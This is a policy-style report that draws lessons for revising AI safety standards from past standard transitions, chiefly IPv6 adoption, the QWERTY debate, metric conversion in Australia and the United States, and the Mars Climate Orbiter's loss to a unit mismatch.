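# Lessons from Costly Technical Standard Transitions for Revising AI Safety Standards

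## What technical standards are and why replacing them is costly

A technical standard is a documented rule, format or test method that many parties follow so that their products, measurements or claims are compatible. Standards specify the thread on a screw, the voltage at a socket and the layout of an internet address. Once equipment, contracts and habits have come to depend on a standard, moving to a better one means converting all of them. This transition can take decades or fail. Companies, governments and standards bodies are now writing safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and they can expect to replace much of what they write because the understanding behind it is still changing.

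Electropedia's *standard* (2013) gives a narrower, formal definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, under which a standard must be a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Many influential standards, including the typewriter keyboard, began without meeting either condition.

Standards do different jobs. An interoperability standard lets separately built things work together. The Internet Protocol, for example, specifies how computers address the data they exchange. Network operators have been moving to its newer version, IPv6, since the 1990s and have not finished. A measurement or test standard makes results comparable. In a fire-resistance test, a laboratory exposes a section of wall to a furnace that follows a prescribed temperature curve and rates the wall by how long it takes to fail. A safety requirement sets a level of protection that people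 must reach. Coglianese (2022), in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, gives the example of the International Fire Code, which forbids building owners from letting hazardous piles of combustible waste build up.

### Who writes standards and how they become binding

Formal standards bodies, industry groups and single companies all write standards. In the United States, the formal bodies are several hundred private organisations. OMB's *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular from the White House budget office to federal agencies, sets out the requirements for a consensus body. Such a body must be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, give members time to review drafts and object, hear appeals, and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. Industry groups can be more selective.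 The Open Handset Alliance, launched in 2007, brought together application developers, hardware makers and network operators around the Android phone platform. A single company can also set a standard by selling a product that others copy, as the arms maker Remington did with its typewriter.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, compare how an industry can arrive at products that work together. Users may choose independently until one design prevails, firms may negotiate in a standards body, everyone may follow a leader, or someone may build converters between rival designs. These paths differ in how likely they are to produce agreement, how long they take, and how much room they leave for later competition and innovation.

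A standard from a private body does not bind anyone by itself. World Trade Organization rules rely on the distinction between voluntary standards and mandatory technical regulations, but *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* finds that the treaty's unclear definition of a standard leaves the boundary uncertain. In practice, a voluntary standard can become mandatory in several ways.

The most direct way to give a standard legal force is incorporation by reference. In the United States, an agency issues a rule that identifies a published document without reprinting it, the Office of the Federal Register approves the reference, and the document becomes part of the law (Penn Program on Regulation, 2022). *U.S. Standards System*, a guide to how the government uses private standards, gives the example of the US workplace safety agency incorporating the National Electrical Code. An agency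 may also accept a standard as one way to comply with a rule while allowing others, and the European Union's harmonised standards work on a similar principle. Outside regulation, a buyer can make conformity a condition of a contract, and courts in negligence cases may use an industry standard to establish what care a company owed, as Coglianese points out.

Government purchasing also reinforces existing standards. Under a 1995 statute, US agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and procurement unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency that writes its own standard instead must report why. The Department of Defense has replaced many military specifications with private standards to comply with the statute and to save money.

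Each of these ties makes a standard harder to revise. A US regulation incorporates one particular edition of a standard, and that edition remains the law until the agency amends its rule. A manufacturer may therefore still be legally required to follow the old edition after the standards body has published a new one. For this reason, OMB asks agencies to consider, before adopting a standard, how the standards body maintains its documents and how much knowledge and technology have changed since the last revision.

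### Network effects and switching costs

An old standard's installed base is the equipment, software, contracts and habits that people have built on it. It costs money to convert that base, keep it running or abandon it, and users bear these legacy costs whether or not the new standard is better. The switching cost is the part a user pays to move to the new standard. Many standards also have a network effect, meaning that each user benefits when others use the same standard, as a telephone owner benefits when other people have telephones.

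An invented example shows how these forces combine. Suppose that each user gets a benefit equal to 100 times the share of users on the same standard, that the new standard is worth an extra 50 however many people use it, and that switching costs 30. While everyone uses the old standard, each user gets 100. Once a share *x* of users has moved, a user who joins them gets 100*x* + 50 − 30, and a user who stays gets 100(1 − *x*).

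| Situation | Benefit of staying | Benefit of moving | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user moves alone | 100 | 0 + 50 − 30 = 20 | −80 |
| Everyone moves together | 100 | 100 + 50 − 30 = 120 | +20 |
| 40% have already moved | 60 | 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 | 0 |
| One user moves alone with a converter costing 10 | 100 | 100 + 50 − 30 − 10 = 110 | +10 |
| Everyone moves, but a patch has added 25 to the old standard | 125 | 100 + 50 − 30 = 120 | −5 |

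All users would be better off if they switched to the new standard together, but none has a reason to go first. Once 40 per cent have switched, the rest have a reason to follow, and each departure makes the old standard less useful and the next departure more attractive.

A converter lets a user who switches alone keep reaching everybody on the old standard. The first user to switch comes out ahead by 10 if the converter costs 10, but would lose 5 if it cost 25, and so would not switch. A patch to the old standard weakens the reason to switch. Moving together was worth only 20 to each user, so a patch worth more than that removes the case for leaving. People who keep patching may therefore be making a sensible choice, at least until the patches stop working.

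*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that users can switch standards too slowly or too readily. When users must switch gradually, the first to do so bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. This can produce excess inertia, in which users stay with a standard although changing would benefit them overall. But switching also strands those who cannot follow, and the users who leave have no reason to count that loss, so they can switch too readily, which is called excess momentum.

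Excess momentum can occur with the same invented numbers. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users are newcomers with nothing to convert, and the other 40 own equipment that nobody can convert. If the newcomers all choose the new standard, each gets 60 + 50 = 110, compared with 100 if they had all joined the old one. The other 40 users fall from 100 to 40 each. The average benefit across all users drops from 100 to 82, even though the newcomers gain.

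Laboratory evidence suggests that going first is the harder part of switching platforms. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016) tested an earlier model by Farrell and Saloner in which two players decide whether to leave an old platform. Each player has a value for the new platform, between 0 and 10, that the other doesn't know. In the main version, two players who both stay receive 7 each. A player who moves alone receives their own value, and the one left behind receives 5. Players who move together each receive their own value plus 2, so anyone with a value above 5 would prefer a joint move. In theory, though, a player should lead only with a value above 6, because a leader risks ending up alone. Two players with values of 5.5 would therefore both stay, even though both would prefer to move together.

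The participants followed readily once the other player had moved, but they were even more reluctant to move first than the theory predicts. Letting them exchange non-binding messages beforehand improved the outcome. Insuring first movers against failure, or subsidising a joint move, made the outcome less efficient, because a subsidy can also push people onto a platform that is worth less to them. A two-player game leaves out most of what happens in an industry, but the results give some reason to try communication before financial incentives.

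### The QWERTY dispute

Claims of excess inertia are hard to prove, since a standard may also persist because it is good enough. Economists have argued over this for four decades, using the typewriter keyboard as their test case.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, presented the QWERTY keyboard as an accident that became permanent. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival layouts were on sale. Teachers of touch typing then adapted their method to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. David gave three reasons why QWERTY prevailed. Typists' skills had to match employers' machines, which he called technical interrelatedness. The whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it. And typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change their keys at little expense, so manufacturers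 adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, which David called "the wrong system". His evidence for this included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the rival Dvorak keyboard supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, challenged that evidence and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Their later article in *Reason* magazine, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the Navy study more fully. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 per cent. A comparison group of 18 typists, who received further training on QWERTY, gained only 28 per cent. But the experimenters compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, while for the QWERTY group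 they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid much of the improvement. According to a later investigator, August Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, directed the study.

That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful trial for the US government in 1956. Ten typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. When they kept training alongside ten matched QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced real competition. Newspapers from 1888 and 1889 reported frequent typing contests, and typists on non-QWERTY machines won or set records in some of them.

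Strong's trial is strong evidence against retraining existing typists, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. In the invented example, it bears more on the switching cost of 30 than on the 50 that the new standard might be worth in itself. Computers provide another test, because users can now change layouts in software for free, and few do. They must still relearn how to type, so this shows that the benefit is small compared with the effort of retraining, though it may not be zero.

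In the most recent contribution, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) go further in QWERTY's defence and argue that the layout was a near-optimal answer to a mechanical problem. On the first machines, neighbouring metal typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so the inventors placed letters side by side in the mechanism only if they rarely occur together in English. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, such neighbouring pairs come up 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak. Later machines removed that advantage. For modern keyboards, Galbraith and Kay rely mainly on how often common letter sequences alternate between the hands, which is a weak measure of typing speed, and they acknowledge another model that slightly favours Dvorak.

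Experiments with artificial markets have not settled whether people get stuck on inferior standards. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) reports a study by the economists Hossain and Morgan in which players never got stuck on the inferior platform over sixty runs. *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) reproduced that result, then eliminated it by raising some payoffs that players would not receive in equilibrium.

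David's three causes can keep a standard in place whether or not a better one exists. His claim that the industry chose wrongly needs separate proof, which the Navy study could not provide. Anyone who proposes to replace a standard also needs evidence of the new one's merit from someone without a stake in it, and a separate estimate of what the change will cost.

### Methods of transition

Engineers and governments have a few basic ways to move users from one standard to another. One is a flag day, when everyone switches at once. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967, since drivers could hardly switch one by one. With a flag day, users get the joint gain in the example and nobody takes the loss from moving alone, but it requires an authority that people will obey and equipment that is ready on the date.

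Dual running avoids making everyone switch on the same date. Suppliers support both the old and the new standard for a period, and each user switches when it suits them. However, somebody has to pay for two systems, and users who have not switched feel little pressure to do so. Computers that support several versions of a protocol also need version negotiation, an exchange in which they agree on a version to use.

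A backward-compatible standard works with products made for the old one, as a USB 3 port accepts a USB 2 device. This serves the same purpose as the converter in the example, often at a lower price to the user. But the designers must keep some of the old standard's constraints, and if the old standard was unsafe, they may keep that weakness too.

Deprecation is an official notice that a feature still works, but that people should not start using it and may later lose it. The notice changes only people's expectations, but that can be enough. David observed that a system may win just because buyers expect it to, and Farrell and Saloner found that announcing a product in advance can be critical to its success. Newcomers respond most easily because they have nothing to convert. If users doubt that the feature will ever be removed, few will act on the notice.

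### Three kinds of AI standard

AI has its own safety requirements, test standards and interoperability standards. Safety requirements set out what a developer must do to control a model's risks. Some are legal duties, some are technical standards that spell out those duties, and some are safety frameworks, which are published company policies for testing for severe risks and responding to them. An evaluation protocol sets the tasks, scoring rules and running conditions for testing a model. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, and an agent protocol is a shared convention for connecting them to tools, data or other agents.

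Agent protocols are the most like the invented example, since a toolmaker gains from every agent that can connect to its tool. With evaluation protocols, much of the network effect comes from comparison with past results. A score is meaningful because earlier models took the same test, and scores from a new test can't be compared directly with the old ones. The installed base of a safety requirement consists of compliance procedures, contracts and trained auditors. A particular danger in replacing a safety requirement is that a company or government can use the revision to weaken protection while presenting the change as an update.

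CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on 2022 workshops about standards in other industries to recommend that US agencies set up processes for retesting AI systems as those systems change. It also proposed testbeds to monitor whether AI standards are effective. Such monitoring has to cover the links between standards as well as each standard separately. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70 on a test. If the testers then replace the questions with harder ones, fewer models will score above 70, and the rule will become weaker even though its wording stays the same.

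## Internet addresses: the move from IPv4 to IPv6

Engineers designed version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv6) in the 1990s to replace version 4 (IPv4), which was running short of addresses. In 2026 only about half of internet users have IPv6, and nearly all of them still need IPv4.

An IP address is the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. Computers send data in small blocks called packets, and each packet's header contains the sender's and destination's addresses. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, which allows just under 4.3 billion combinations, or about one for every two people alive. An IPv6 address has 128 bits, which allows more than 340 undecillion (340 followed by 36 zeros), according to Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies* (2020).

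The ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, had already outgrown its addresses once. It started in 1969 with 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines, according to *IPv6* (Huston, 2026). Its operators moved to IPv4 on a single flag day at the start of 1983, when the network was small enough for everyone to change together.

By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and according to one forecast, an important class of addresses would run out in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet standards, delayed the shortage by letting registries hand out addresses in blocks that matched each network's needs more closely. It also looked for a successor to IPv4 with longer addresses. Some engineers wanted to adopt a rival family of protocols, and others proposed significant changes to how the internet worked. In 1994 the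 IETF chose IPv6, which changed little except the length of the address.

Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, writes in *The IPv6 transition* (2024) that IPv6 was no faster, more secure or more versatile than IPv4. Its main benefit was avoiding an address shortage that was still years away, so a company that adopted it early paid for the work without cutting its costs or attracting more customers. Even so, nobody in the early 1990s expected the transition to take more than five years, Huston recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* (2025).

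### Why the two versions cannot communicate directly

Suppose that a laptop has only an IPv4 address and a website has only an IPv6 address.

1. The laptop asks the domain name system, the internet's directory, for the website's address. The directory has only a 128-bit address to give.
2. The laptop has to write the destination into the header of its packet. An IPv4 header has 32 bits of space for it, so the address does not fit and the laptop cannot send the packet.
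3. Starting from the website's end does not help. The laptop has no IPv6 address for the website to send to, and its software could not read an IPv6 header if one arrived.

A machine with both kinds of address can translate between IPv4 and IPv6 devices. This is easier when the IPv6 device starts the exchange, because it can put the IPv4 destination inside a 128-bit IPv6 address and leave the rest to the translator. An IPv4 device can't name an IPv6 destination this way because a 128-bit address doesn't fit inside a 32-bit one.

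A better design for IPv6 could not easily have avoided incompatibility with IPv4, because equipment built to read 32-bit addresses cannot use longer ones. Engineers looked for a protocol that could incorporate IPv4 unchanged but found none that worked.

An early adopter therefore had to run both versions, which network engineers call dual stack. It still needed an IPv4 address for every connection to the rest of the internet, so it paid to run a second system and still faced the address shortage.

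The IETF planned for everyone to run both versions and then switch IPv4 off before the addresses ran out. It gave little thought to how this would happen, and the Internet Architecture Board later tried to close that gap with guidance on transition plans. Software makers and internet providers each had no reason to support IPv6 until the other did.

Operating system makers eventually moved first, but this initially made matters worse. Computers that supported IPv6 were scattered across an IPv4 internet, so engineers built automatic tunnels, which wrap IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. One method, 6to4, failed in 20 to 30 per cent of connections, and its successor, Teredo, in about 40 per cent. Even the connections that worked were slower than IPv4, and users blamed IPv6 rather than the tunnels.

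### How address sharing removed the urgency

Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one public address. In a typical home, the internet provider assigns a public address to the router, and the router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address in the packet header with the public one. It also assigns a port number, a 16-bit label that distinguishes simultaneous connections, and records which device is using that port. The website replies to the public address and port, and the router uses its record to forward the reply to the laptop. A provider can use the same method to put many households behind one public address.

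*IP Addresses Through 2025* (Huston, 2026) reports that NAT now helps more than 30 billion devices share about 3 billion public IPv4 addresses. A very large number of websites can also share one address, because browsers now send the server the name of the requested site.

NAT's decisive advantage over IPv6 was that a network could install it without waiting for anyone else. Like the patch in the earlier invented example, it also weakened the case for moving to IPv6. Many IETF members disliked NAT because it broke the principle that any device could contact any other. The IETF resisted standardising it, perhaps for fear of making it legitimate. Networks installed it anyway, and because manufacturers had no common specification, their products behaved differently. Software developers then had to write extra code to detect which kind of NAT a network used.

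Sharing addresses also causes problems for users. A device behind NAT can open a connection but cannot easily receive one, so it is difficult for users to connect directly to each other. A reader commenting on APNIC's article pointed out that when thousands of people share an address, a website may mistake them for one malicious machine and block them all. Huston acknowledges that services that cannot work behind NAT have largely disappeared from the public internet. NAT's apparent success is therefore partly due to the disappearance of services it did not suit.

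### Who paid for the shortage

The central pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011. Networks that had joined the internet early kept their addresses, while newcomers increasingly had to buy addresses or share them more heavily. Huston counts 4.67 IPv4 addresses per person in the United States and 0.03 in India.

IPv4 addresses sold for just under $10 each before 2016 and for $45 to $60 at the end of 2021. By January 2026 the average had fallen to $22. At that price, a new provider with a million customers would pay $22 million to give each customer an address, or $2.2 million if every ten customers shared one. An established provider with enough addresses would pay nothing and could sell any it did not need.

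While prices were rising, address holders had a reason to wait before selling. Huston attributes the later fall in prices partly to large buyers such as Amazon having bought what they needed, and partly to IPv6 itself. Most browsers and apps use IPv6 when both versions are available, so each service that adds it takes traffic off the shared IPv4 addresses. This reduces demand for more IPv4 addresses and makes it cheaper for everyone else to stay on IPv4. Each departure still makes the old standard less attractive, as in the invented example, but it also eases the shortage of addresses that is IPv4's main defect.

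People who share an IPv4 address with unusually many others often have no IPv6 connection to use instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that in Africa, less than 20 per cent of the traffic from such addresses came from users who also had IPv6.

### How far adoption has gone

The share of Google's users who reach it over IPv6 passed 50 per cent for the first time on 28 March 2026, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026). APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports a lower worldwide share. The network engineer Randy Bush objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), he cited a much lower IPv6 share at a Seattle exchange where networks pass data to each other, though that figure measures traffic rather than users.

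| Source | What it counts | IPv6 share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Users who reach Google's services over IPv6 | 50.1% (28 March 2026) |
| APNIC | Users who can fetch a test item over IPv6, weighted by each country's internet population | 42% (April 2026) |
| Seattle exchange | Traffic passing through one exchange | About 10% (April 2026) |

APNIC runs its test through online advertisements and weights the results to give China and other populous countries their due share, whereas Google has few users in China. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, counts the requests it receives over IPv6. Ford gives an average of 43 per cent across Google, APNIC, Cloudflare and Facebook. If that is a simple average, the Cloudflare and Facebook figures average about 40 per cent. The Seattle figure is lower partly because large video and content companies, which use IPv6 heavily, store copies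 of their content inside internet providers' networks, so much of their traffic never crosses an exchange.

Websites lag behind users in adopting IPv6. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) found that over 40 per cent of top websites support IPv6 on their main address, but few deliver every image, script and advertisement on the page over it. A user with only IPv6 would find much of the web missing or broken.

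IPv6 adoption varies widely by country. Ford lists France at 73 per cent, India at 72, Italy at 17, Spain at 10 and Egypt at 4. Mobile networks have generally moved faster than corporate ones. Running both versions was too expensive to be practical under third-generation (3G) technology, but 4G removed the extra cost just as operators were rebuilding their networks. Corporate customers have been much more cautious, and Huston believes that their demand for IPv4 drove Amazon's purchases. Google's daily figures also suggest that corporate networks lag, since the 50.1 per cent reading and the previous peak of 49.56 per cent, in June 2025, both fell on Saturdays, when fewer people connect from offices.

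### Coordinated launches and government deadlines

Large web companies feared that turning on IPv6 would cut off users with faulty connections. On 8 June 2011, several of them turned it on together for 24 hours to test this. A year later, on World IPv6 Launch day, participants turned it on permanently. A company acting alone might have lost users to its rivals, and a common date reduced that risk without a subsidy or legal order. APNIC measured a rise in IPv6 use from 0.5 per cent in 2012 to 17.4 per cent at the start of 2018. The launch probably helped, but its separate effect is unknown because the IPv4 address pool had just run out and 4G was spreading.

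The US government relied on deadlines. From 2005 it told federal agencies to enable IPv6 on their main networks by 2008, on public servers by the end of fiscal 2012, and on related internal software by the end of fiscal 2014. Some agencies were still working on those tasks when the White House budget office issued a stricter order, *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Vought, 2020). The order described running IPv4 and IPv6 together as "overly complex to maintain and unnecessary". It required agencies to run 20 per cent of their networked equipment on IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal 2023, 50 per cent a year later, and 80 per cent by 30 September 2025. The Department of Commerce set itself the harder goal of phasing out IPv4 on all its systems by that final date.

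TIGTA's audit *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements in Its Transition* (2024) found that the US tax agency had fallen far short of federal IPv6 requirements. At the end of fiscal 2023, 28 of the agency's more than 200,000 devices were IPv6-only. The IRS had taken 18 of them offline because of communication problems, and the other ten were in development or test environments. The IRS had instead aimed to make 85 per cent of its equipment capable of using both IPv4 and IPv6.

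The IRS argued that removing IPv4 would cut off taxpayers and partners who lacked IPv6. To prevent this, the order already let agencies keep IPv4 on the public-facing side of a service while running the systems behind it on IPv6 alone. But an IRS official said that the agency could not switch until every device on its network and every outside connection could use IPv6. The IRS thus faced the same mutual dependence as the internet as a whole.

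*If Not Now, When?*, an HSToday opinion article by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, reports that by October 2025 no agency had publicly announced reaching 80 per cent. The article infers from this that agencies fell well short, which is plausible given the IRS results but is not an official count. The article attributes the shortfall to old systems, tight budgets, a lack of expertise, incomplete products, aversion to risk and the absence of any real penalty. The Defense Department adopted an estimate of $558 million for its own transition work from fiscal 2023 to 2030, according to GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6*.

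The government could also convert its equipment more cheaply, and gradually, through routine replacement. Since a December 2009 rule, agencies have had to require IPv6 capability when they buy network technology, unless an official grants a waiver. This works only if buyers check what they are getting. Auditors found missing or inaccurate IPv6 paperwork in 8 of the 12 IRS purchases they examined. Other agencies discovered that equipment sold as IPv6-capable could carry IPv6 traffic but depended on security and monitoring tools built around IPv4.

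Brazil has had more success with a broader programme. IPv6 reached 60 per cent of the country's internet users on 28 October 2026. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* credits this to two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training. Telecompaper's *Brazilian regulator seeks to boost IPv6 adoption* reports that the regulator is now adding targets for equipment, content and small internet providers, which its 2015 rules left out. Brazil's programme has mainly promoted adding IPv6, which is easier than removing IPv4, and nobody can say how far adoption would have risen without the programme.

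### Competing explanations for the delay

Networks had to run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side for a long period because IPv6 is not backward compatible with IPv4. This incompatibility does not explain why France is so far ahead of Spain, since both countries faced it. A shortage of addresses does not explain the gap either, because Spain has only 0.68 IPv4 addresses per person to France's 1.26 and so had more reason to move. Most African countries also have low adoption, even though African networks hold only about 3 per cent of the world's allocated addresses.

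The absence of a reward for moving first fits the record better, because networks tended to move when they had their own reasons to. Reliance Jio, a newer Indian mobile operator, had no large IPv4 investment to protect and built its network mainly on IPv6. APNIC says that this approach can lower a new entrant's total costs, while older providers sensibly try to get full value from their existing networks. Some operators of large AI systems now also have a reason to move, because their clusters can exhaust even the private IPv4 addresses available inside a network. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google began offering IPv6-only machines in November 2026 to relieve this shortage.

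NAT explains much of the timing, since it let networks keep growing after new addresses ran out. Huston argues that the internet no longer needs a unique address for every device, because users find services by name and content companies deliver most material from nearby servers. He says this is why US adoption stayed flat from mid-2019 to 2024. Some readers objected that he was describing a centralised web and dismissing direct communication between users, which was part of the internet's original purpose.

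Weak enforcement helps explain the missed US targets, but it was probably not the main cause of the worldwide delay. No government controls all the networks that its agencies must reach. A few large companies have often had more influence than governments. Customers use IPv6 much more on cloud platforms that turn it on by default than on those that leave the choice to them.

APNIC argues that IPv6 has not failed. Around half of Google's users now reach it over IPv6, many without knowing it, and nobody had to cut off the other half. Providers could replace equipment when it suited them, which a single worldwide switchover date would not have allowed. But running both protocols is expensive, and nothing forces it to end. Huston would call the transition complete when a provider can offer a viable service over IPv6 alone. In 2024 he calculated that if IPv6 use kept growing at its linear rate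 since 2020, it would reach all users in late 2045.

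## Government deadlines: metric units and digital television

US agencies missed their IPv6 deadlines partly because they depended on networks outside the government's control. Governments have more power over the units on road signs and television broadcast signals, but their deadlines for changing these have had mixed results. Australia converted most of its economy from imperial to metric units in about ten years. The United States began the same change soon afterwards but never finished it. It did end analogue television in 2009, four months later than planned.

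### Metric conversion in Australia

Australia inherited miles, pounds and gallons from Britain. In 1967 its Senate appointed a committee to consider replacing them with metric units. According to the Senate's history of the inquiry, the committee questioned 141 witnesses and unanimously recommended conversion, mainly because most world trade already used metric units. The country had also just adopted a decimal currency.

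Australia's *Metric Conversion Act 1970* aimed to make metric the "sole system of measurement of physical quantities". It created a Metric Conversion Board to advise the responsible minister and use any powers he delegated to it. The Act contained no penalties. Edward B., summarising Kevin Wilks's official history on a mailing list, notes that legal force came from amending the state and federal laws that specified units.

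Officials called the programme voluntary, meaning that each industry could choose how and when to convert, but not whether to. The Board set up committees for individual sectors, such as beef, timber and road transport, with members nominated by industry associations and government departments. Each committee drafted a plan, invited comment from those affected and published the agreed version, usually with a target date called an M-day. The Board coordinated the dates of related industries. Sven's post on a pro-metric blog, *And now for something completely different*, quotes Wilks at length and says that the Board never tried to force a decision on an industry committee.

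The wool industry had converted by the end of 1971. Weather reports followed on 1 September 1972, when the Bureau of Meteorology stopped using Fahrenheit altogether because it believed people would learn Celsius more slowly if they heard both. It ran jingles about "frosty fives" and "flaming forties" to help them. Primary schools began teaching metric units in 1972 and secondary schools in 1973, and most industries had converted by the end of 1974.

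Australia changed its road signs in July 1974. Workers had already put up covered metric signs beside the old ones, and during that month they uncovered the new signs and removed the old. Metric Views' *50 years of metric road signs in Australia* (2024) quotes Wilks's account that practically every sign in the country changed within the month. Carmakers had been fitting speedometers that showed both miles and kilometres per hour for about a year beforehand. The government spent A$200,000 on publicity, and the Board distributed 2.5 million pamphlets. Opponents had predicted slaughter on the roads, but Wilks reports that it did not occur.

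Some industries redesigned their products as well as relabelling them, which is called hard conversion. The building industry, for example, changed the minimum ceiling height from 8 feet (2,438 millimetres) to 2,400 millimetres, so that standard sheets measuring 2,400 by 1,200 would fit a wall without cutting. Soft conversion changes only the label, which costs less but brings few of the benefits.

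Shops were the hardest sector to convert. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so a butcher who switched alone might have had to advertise meat at $2.20 a kilogram next door to a rival charging $1 a pound. *Getting a Better Understanding of the Metric System* (1978), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that shopkeepers in the countries it examined would not convert their scales unless everyone did. Governments therefore set dates after which only metric scales were legal for trade. The Australian Board reached the same conclusion in its final report, excerpted in the UK Metric Association's *Australian experience*. It found that in fiercely competitive trades, voluntary change prolonged the confusion, whereas compulsory change after suitable preparation produced orderly trading "almost overnight". The Board was judging its own work, and GAO relied mostly on information from the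 national metric boards, so neither account is fully independent.

Australian businesses and households generally paid their own metric conversion costs. The federal government gave the states A$18 million, let businesses write off conversion spending faster for tax purposes, and waived sales tax and import duty on conversion kits. Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of the total cost. Opponents put it at A$2.5 billion, which Wilks calculated as A$179 per person, or about A$18 a year for ten years. Such figures may include spending that would have happened anyway. Petrol pumps, for example, needed replacing because petrol was approaching $1 a gallon and their mechanical counters could not show higher prices.

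By 1981 the Board considered Australia more than 90 per cent metric. Parliament's 1984 *Weights and Measures (National Standards)* amendments kept the goal of making metric the only system of measurement, though Australians can still order a pint of beer.

### Voluntary conversion in the United States

The US Congress legalised metric units in 1866 without requiring anyone to use them. In 1971 the Department of Commerce recommended a planned conversion over ten years. The Senate passed a bill for such a conversion in 1972, but the House of Representatives did not act on it. Congress dropped the ten-year target from the law it eventually passed.

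The US *Metric Conversion Act of 1975* created a US Metric Board to "coordinate the voluntary conversion to the metric system". "Voluntary" meant each business could decide whether to convert at all. The 17-member Board could plan, educate and advise, but had no power to compel anyone and was not supposed to advocate metric units. The Act set no deadline and provided no money for conversion. The Senate did not confirm the Board's members until 1978, whereas Australia's Board had met within a month of its law.

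When GAO surveyed businesses and the public in 1978, fewer than 20 per cent knew what the policy was, and 42 per cent of small businesses thought conversion was compulsory. Most businesses also thought conversion was inevitable in their industry, and GAO found that this belief drove conversion at least as much as any expected benefit. But without a common date, a company could not know when its suppliers and customers would be ready.

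Industries therefore made different choices. Wine producers were due to finish converting their bottles by January 1979 and distillers by January 1980. Some soft-drink companies introduced metric bottles when they launched new containers, while brewers and dairies saw no benefit and kept their old sizes. Large companies that chose to convert could effectively force their suppliers to follow. Consumers did not always gain, since the unit prices of most converted wines and spirits rose by more than those of unconverted products, in some cases by 11 per cent more.

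The Board told Congress in 1981 that it lacked the mandate to bring about national conversion, according to *The United States and the Metric System* (1997), a short history by NIST, the federal measurement agency. The Reagan administration abolished the Board in 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *Metric Conversion and the Federal Role* says the public had largely ignored the Board's efforts and sometimes fiercely opposed them.

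Congress tried again in 1988, this time through the government's own spending. It declared metric the preferred system for trade and told federal agencies to use it in purchasing and grants by the end of 1992, where economically feasible. GAO's *Metric Conversion* (1994) found that progress was "only inching along". Most available products were non-metric, and the government bought too small a share of them to persuade manufacturers to change.

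The Federal Highway Administration set a deadline of 30 September 1996 for converting the country's road signs to metric units. When it asked for comments in 1993, 2,288 of the 2,731 people and organisations that replied opposed the change, most of them because of the cost. Congress then barred the use of federal highway funds for metric signs, and the agency postponed the deadline. A 1995 law removed the agency's power to require metric signs, according to the US Metric Association.

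GAO's *Highway Signs* (1995) gives two rough estimates of what the conversion would have cost. Canada changed about 241,000 signs in two months in 1977, at a cost of $55.70 each in 1995 US dollars. At that price, converting the estimated 6 million signs in the United States would have cost $334 million. Alabama's estimate of $70 per sign gave a total of $420 million. Neither figure included public education, and federal officials called the number of signs a "guesstimate".

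The states told the Federal Highway Administration that metric conversion had cost them about $73 million between 1992 and 1997, though the full change never took place. The United States has no completion figure comparable to Australia's 90 per cent. In 1997 NIST described it as the only industrialised country that did not mainly use metric units, although its car, drug and computer makers already used them widely. The country was using both systems, with no date set for ending the overlap.

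### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, valued at $125 million in press reports, because of a mistake that is possible only when two systems of units are in use. The spacecraft was sent to study Martian weather. During the nine-month journey it periodically fired small thrusters to slow the spinning flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, and navigators had to account for this when they calculated its path.

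Software on the ground calculated how much each thruster firing pushed the craft and sent the result to the navigators in a data file. The specification required the figures in newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the software supplied them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. Firings were also 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the craft's single solar panel.

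The navigators had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point. After the loss, they used corrected figures to calculate that it had come within 57 kilometres of the surface, when engineers thought the lowest altitude it could survive was 80 kilometres.

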